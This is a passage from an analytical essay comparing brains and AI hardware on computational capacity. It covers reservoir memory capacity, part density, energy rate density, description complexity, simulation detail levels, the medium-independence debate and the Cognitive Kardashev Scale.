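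The simple readout is meant to ensure that only the system's own computation is counted, but a different readout can change how two systems compare. The two three-state systems both score 3 with a weighted sum. If the readout could also multiply states together, the delay line would score 7, because it could form every product of its three stored inputs. The other system would still score 3, because it stores only two inputs. An engineer with a powerful processor after the reservoir might therefore prefer the delay line.

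The total doesn't depend on energy use or speed, so a system with a total of 3 has the same total whether each step takes a nanosecond or a day. It also doesn't measure learning inside the system, because only the readout's weights change. An artificial network with random weights can have the same total as a fully trained one with the same number of independent states, even though only the trained one performs a useful task.

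None of the measurements above covers a whole brain or a large AI chip. The nearest work on whole brains uses simulated networks wired according to brain scans. *Computational memory capacity predicts aging and cognitive decline* calculates the linear memory capacity of such networks for 636 people and finds it is related to age and cognitive performance. This capacity may be useful for studying ageing, but it is a property of the simulation. *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, which takes a similar approach, cautions against confusing this kind of computation with what a living brain does.

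Measuring a real human brain would be impractical even if someone could record from every neuron. The experiment needs more time steps than there are states, or every function will score 1 by chance. With 86 billion neurons and steps of 10 milliseconds, just reaching that minimum would take 27 years, and an accurate result would take much longer.

Capacity would be easier to measure for a digital chip, but the result would only restate the size of the chip's memory. A Rubin GPU can store 288 billion 8-bit numbers, so a program that used the whole memory as a delay line would score about 288 billion, or 2.3 trillion if the inputs were single bits.

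## Can the complexity of the material serve as a measure of capacity?

Brain tissue looks far more intricate than silicon, but this difference is hard to use as a measure of computational capacity because "material complexity" has no agreed definition. *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric* (Solis, 2023) mentions a list of more than 40 complexity measures collected by the physicist Seth Lloyd, none of which has become standard. *The Problem with the Concept of Complexity* adds that ideas about complexity are closely tied to ideas about human progress, which differ between cultures.

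The complexity of the material in a brain or chip could mean the number of parts in a given volume, the energy flowing through each kilogram, or the length of a full description of the system.

### Parts per cubic millimetre

A human brain takes up about 1.4 litres, so its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses work out at 70 to 700 million per cubic millimetre. The H100's processor has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. If the silicon is 0.8 millimetres thick, that is 120 million transistors per cubic millimetre, which is within the brain's range. But the result depends on what counts as a part and how much of the chip counts as volume:

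| What is counted | H100, per mm³ | Brain, per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the full thickness of silicon; synapses | 120 million | 70–700 million |
| Transistors in the top 0.01 mm; synapses | 10 billion | 70–700 million |
| 8-bit multipliers; synapses | 41,000 | 70–700 million |
| Bits in the chip's DRAM; bits in synapses | 1.6 billion | 0.3–3.4 billion |
| Atoms | 5 × 10^19 | 10^20 |

The second row makes sense because the transistors all sit near the surface of the silicon. The third uses an estimate, cited by Carlsmith, that a digital 8-bit multiplier takes 3,000 transistors. The fourth assumes 4.7 bits per synapse and a 16-gigabyte stack of DRAM that takes up 80 cubic millimetres. Depending on the row, the chip can be 140 times denser than the brain or 17,000 times less dense. Brain tissue has twice as many atoms per unit volume as silicon, but water does too, so the higher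 count isn't evidence of greater capacity.

Cannell tries to choose the parts on physical grounds. *Brain Efficiency* treats each atom or molecule as a tiny computing device subject to the Landauer limit, and uses this model to predict how small the working parts of brains and computers can be. Whether the predicted minimum is a true physical limit or only describes familiar designs is open to dispute, as it is for the model's predictions about wires. Even if the minimum were correct, we would know only how many devices could fit into a space, not how often they act or whether they do anything useful. The performance density in US export rules avoids part of this problem by counting operations per square millimetre instead of parts.

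### Energy flow per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, proposes measuring complexity by energy rate density, which is the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. For a human brain, this is

20 W ÷ 1.35 kg = 15 watts per kilogram

or 1.5 × 10^5 in Chaisson's units of ergs per second per gram. Chaisson argues that every organised system, from a star to a city, needs a flow of energy to maintain its order, and that energy is much easier to measure than information. Dividing by mass is necessary because a star uses far more energy than a flower but is simpler.

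A second paper, by Chaisson (2014), gives values for whole computers. The table combines them with other values by Chaisson, some from an earlier book that Solis discusses.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Average plant | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s | 6.4 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s | 32 |
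| *E. coli* bacteria | 100 |
| *Azotobacter*, a soil bacterium | 1,000 |
| Fighter jet | up to 8,200 |
| Pentium II computer chip | 10,000,000 |

The values rise in a plausible order from stars to plants to animals to brains. But some bacteria score higher than brains, and the Pentium II scores nearly 700,000 times higher. Chaisson accepts that computer chips are more complex than brains because they process numbers faster, but warns that the measure is "not necessarily of intelligence". Solis objects that Chaisson doesn't compare the results with any other measure of complexity. If we respond to every surprising result by concluding that the object is more complex than we thought, no result could count against the measure.

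The result also depends heavily on which parts of the hardware are counted. A chip drawing 30 watts would have to weigh 3 milligrams to reach the Pentium II's value, so that figure seems to include only a thin layer of silicon. The H100's silicon weighs about 1.5 grams. If nearly all of the H100's 700 watts passes through that silicon, its value is around 460,000 watts per kilogram. But a typical server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and weighs about 130 kilograms, which gives only 78 watts per kilogram. That is still five times the brain's value, compared with 30,000 times for the silicon alone.

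A more basic problem is that energy rate density rises when a system wastes energy. It is the product of two quantities from earlier sections:

watts per kilogram = (operations per second per kilogram) × (joules per operation)

Halving a chip's energy per operation without changing its speed or weight would halve its score. Solis similarly notes that Chaisson's figures include wasted energy and so make efficient systems look simple. A 3,000-watt electric kettle that weighs 2.5 kilograms when full scores 1,200 watts per kilogram, 80 times as much as a brain.

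Energy rate density has little to do with computing, as the history of computers shows. It rose about fourfold from ENIAC to the laptop. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions per second and the laptop could do billions, so speed rose at least several hundred thousand times. Nearly all of that gain came from using less energy per operation, which lowers energy rate density. A device with a high energy rate density must shed a lot of heat for its weight, so the measure is useful for designing cooling systems.

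### The length and depth of a description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some agreed computer. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in the 1980s, is roughly the time that the shortest program that prints a string takes to run. Both of these strings are shallow, since a computer can print them quickly. The result of a long calculation is deep if no short program can produce it more quickly.

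The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object when any piece already built can be reused. You can build ABABABAB by joining A and B, then two copies of AB, then two copies of ABAB, so its index is 3. A string of eight different letters takes seven steps. Chemists have mainly used the index on molecules, as a possible sign of life.

To apply any of these measures to a brain or a chip, we first have to decide what to describe. A memory chip with a trillion identical empty cells has a short description, because it only has to specify one cell and how many times to repeat it. Its assembly index is also low, because 40 doublings turn one finished cell into about a trillion. If someone fills the memory with random bits, the shortest description of its contents grows to about a trillion bits, but the chip can still do exactly the same things as before.

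The choice of what to describe is just as important for a brain. The human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 0.8 gigabytes. A list of every synapse's target in one adult brain would fill 450 to 4,500 terabytes, at least half a million times as much. The genome helps to specify how a brain grows, while the list also records the results of chance and experience. Genome length is a poor guide to what a brain can do. Chaisson points out that wheat has 17 billion base pairs and a lungfish about 133 billion, and gives this as one reason for preferring energy to information as a measure of complexity.

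Another obstacle is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so researchers use compression software, which gives an upper limit. Neuroscientists use compression to calculate the perturbational complexity index. They stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response, and measure how far it can be compressed. The response is usually harder to compress when a person is awake than in dreamless sleep. The index helps doctors judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, but it measures the brain's activity rather than its material, which is the same whether the person is awake or asleep.

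Work on materials themselves seems to be at an early stage. A forum post, *An algorithmic complexity benchmarking system compatible with Material Based Intelligence (MBI)*, looks for collaborators to extend such a benchmark to self-organising materials, but it reports no measurements. A long or deep description doesn't imply an ability to compute, which would be a difficulty for any such project. A page of random digits has a long description, and a printed table of results from a year-long calculation may be very deep, but neither can compute anything.

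### From groups of neurons to single molecules

The amount of detail in the model also explains why Sandberg and Bostrom's highest estimate for simulating a brain is 10^28 times their lowest. Most of their estimates are the product of the number of items, the FLOP needed to update each one, and the number of updates per second.

| What the model follows | Items | FLOP per item | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
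|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Connections between spiking neurons | 10^15 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Small chemicals in each section | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

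(The entries for spiking neurons multiply to 10^19, but Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^18.)

Between the first row and the last, the number of updates per second grows by a factor of 10^13, the number of items by 10^12, and the FLOP per item by 10^3. The extra computation comes at least as much from following fast molecular motion as from the number of parts. Carlsmith's preferred figure is also 10^15, though it comes from counting spikes at individual synapses.

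The main objection to using these figures as a measure of capacity is that a system can be very hard to simulate and still compute very little, as in Carlsmith's hurricane example. Simulating the about 10^25 molecules in 300 grams of water with the same method would also take 10^43 FLOP/s, so by this standard a glass of water has the capacity of a human brain. The figure for a brain an hour after death would be nearly the same as for a living one.

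Chips show the same gap between the computation a device performs and the computation needed to simulate its material. Suppose a simulation of an H100 used 10 FLOP for each of its 80 billion transistors on each of 1.8 billion clock cycles per second. It would need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 700,000 times the chip's own 8-bit peak. That figure does not measure the H100's useful operations, because its designers made sure that most of what happens inside a transistor has no effect on the answer. Comparing the FLOP/s needed to simulate a brain's molecules with a chip's advertised rate therefore mixes two levels of detail.

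Nobody has a designer's account of which details of a brain matter. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest finding out by simulating small pieces of tissue as precisely as possible, then removing detail until the simulation's behaviour changes. Like Carlsmith's estimate, the result would be only an upper limit on the computation needed, but it would rule out levels of detail that don't affect what the brain does.

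### Does thinking depend on living cells?

Some philosophers argue that a description of a brain, unlike one of a chip, can leave out very little of the physical detail. Most have assumed that computation in general doesn't depend on such detail. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes a common view that computation is an abstract procedure that many different materials can carry out. On this view, if the brain computes, its computations don't depend on being done by neurons. Digestion, by contrast, has to act on particular chemicals.

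The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), asks whether another material could do the brain's work in practice. By Chirimuuta's definition, what a system does is practically medium independent if it has a formal description that meets two conditions:

- People could feasibly build something that follows the description from a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells, with resources they can reasonably expect to have.
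- The description accounts for everything the system is known to be able to do.

Morse code passes easily, because a lamp, a buzzer or a pencil can all produce dots and dashes. Chirimuuta thinks a brain probably fails. Existing artificial networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the brain's chemical signals. A model that included all the chemistry might meet the second but would take too many resources to run.

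The argument for this is about efficiency. Suppose you signal to a partner with your arm. If you agree on two positions, up and down, each signal carries 1 bit. If your partner can tell 16 angles apart, each carries 4 bits for about the same effort, but the code is harder to transfer to something that doesn't bend like an arm. A system that works in any material has to ignore most of each material's properties and spend resources on stopping them from interfering. Chirimuuta's example is the fans that cool computers. *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, concludes that medium independence is never the efficient choice.

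Neurons use a lot of energy, so brains had to evolve to use it sparingly. They reuse chemical reactions that cells already had, and use energy-intensive spikes only for signals that must be fast or travel far. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware isn't feasible, and that the only feasible route to it is probably through living tissue.

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Zoe Drayson have defended medium independence against earlier versions of this case. Piccinini and Neal Anderson argue that artificial networks can already carry out computations similar to those of the visual system, which suggests that the computations don't depend on neurons. They also deny that medium independence is a habit of thought taken from digital computers, since they think it applies to all computation. According to Chirimuuta, Drayson accepts that the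 properties of neural tissue affect how a brain processes information. But on this account, Drayson also holds that to compute is to carry out a formal procedure, and that no formal procedure requires a particular material.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Williams's *Two senses of medium independence* distinguishes descriptions of abstract mathematical objects from descriptions that leave out physical details. Chirimuuta uses this distinction to argue that a successful simplified model doesn't show that the brain itself follows a formal procedure. That seems right, but Piccinini and Drayson could accept her point and still be right about computation in principle. Their replies don't address whether a silicon version would be practical, which is what matters for measuring capacity.

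Chirimuuta doesn't calculate the cost, but Sandberg and Bostrom's levels make a rough attempt possible. NVIDIA's site of 40,000 Rubin GPUs has a combined 8-bit peak of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s and draws 100 megawatts:

| Detail needed | FLOP/s | Sites needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | less than 1% of one | 0.14 MW |
| Electrical state of sections of neurons | 10^22 | 14 | 1.4 GW |
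| Small chemicals | 10^25 | 14,000 | 1.4 TW |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 1.4 billion | 140,000 TW |

These figures are optimistic because they assume peak rates, 8-bit arithmetic and enough memory and bandwidth. Even so, they show that the argument depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Simulating spiking neurons is feasible, while tracking small chemicals would use about 7% of the power humanity now uses. Tracking the states and locations of protein complexes would use thousands of times more power than humanity has. Chirimuuta's conclusion is plausible if a brain's abilities depend on its detailed chemistry and no shortcut can replace that chemistry. The cost argument gives some reason to expect that the abilities depend on the chemistry, but much less reason to expect that no shortcut exists. A cell might use a complicated reaction to do something simple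 because the reaction was already there.

Engineers also have far more energy available than evolution did. The Rubin site draws as much power as five million brains, so a silicon system could be millions of times less efficient than a brain and still be feasible. Brains have some of the same overheads as computers, too. Mammals use a great deal of energy to keep their body temperature steady, which does for neurons some of what fans do for chips. And spikes are nearly all-or-nothing, so even brains use something like the two-position code to send signals over long distances.

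Language models are a partial test of whether matching the brain's abilities requires its complex material. They run on digital chips and leave out nearly all of the brain's chemistry, yet they can hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems. A busy data centre can produce text using less energy per word than a person uses to speak. This is strong evidence that many intellectual tasks don't need living cells, and that imitating the brain's material isn't the only practical way to match its results.

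It doesn't refute Chirimuuta's claim, which is narrower. Chirimuuta uses "human-like" to mean having the whole set of human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own methods. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" kind of intelligence. People and models certainly learn very differently. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, a person listening day and night to speech at 200 words per minute would need about 70,000 years to hear that much. But the definition makes the claim hard to test, since a machine could outperform people at every measurable task and still not count as human-like. Evidence from tasks is more useful than evidence from materials for estimating what a machine can do.

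### The Cognitive Kardashev Scale

In 1964, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation uses about as much as reaches its planet from its star, Type II uses the star's whole output, and Type III uses a galaxy's. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma converts power into computing:

computing rate = total power × share used for computing × FLOP per joule

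Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sharma assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule, well below the peak efficiency of current chips, to allow for data movement, cooling and idle time. If all of humanity's power went to computing, it would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Sharma divides this by 10^16 FLOP/s per brain to get 2 billion "brain-equivalents". A more realistic 1% of that power would support 20 million, and 1% of a Type I civilisation's power could support 10 billion. By the same method, the AI computing in the world's data centres in 2024 came to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brain-equivalents.

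The paper's subtitle refers to a "material envelope", but the formula has no term for materials. It converts energy to FLOP/s using the efficiency of ordinary chips. For a civilisation with neuromorphic or in-memory hardware, the formula would need a different efficiency, and calculating it would require deciding what counts as an operation. The scale therefore has the same problems as FLOP/s, described in earlier sections.

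The comparison with brains depends on them even more heavily. Sharma assumes that a brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and divides by 20 watts, which gives 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. The paper's claim that the brain is far more efficient than AI hardware follows from this assumed rate, not from a separate measurement. Sharma also says that a brain outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition, but by the paper's own figures, matching a brain's FLOP/s would take 1,000 to 100,000 watts. The paper cites no test in which a brain and a chip did the same task.

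Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine cognition. This becomes less certain when we include the materials missing from the formula. Humanity's whole power supply could run 8 billion Rubin GPUs at 2,500 watts each, about one for every person alive. Manufacturing them would take silicon, factories and time, which the formula leaves out. Together they would have 2.3 × 10^21 bytes of memory. Sharma estimates a brain's memory at 10^15 bytes but doesn't include it in the calculation. If each brain-equivalent needed that much, the GPUs could hold 2.3 million of them instead of 2 billion.
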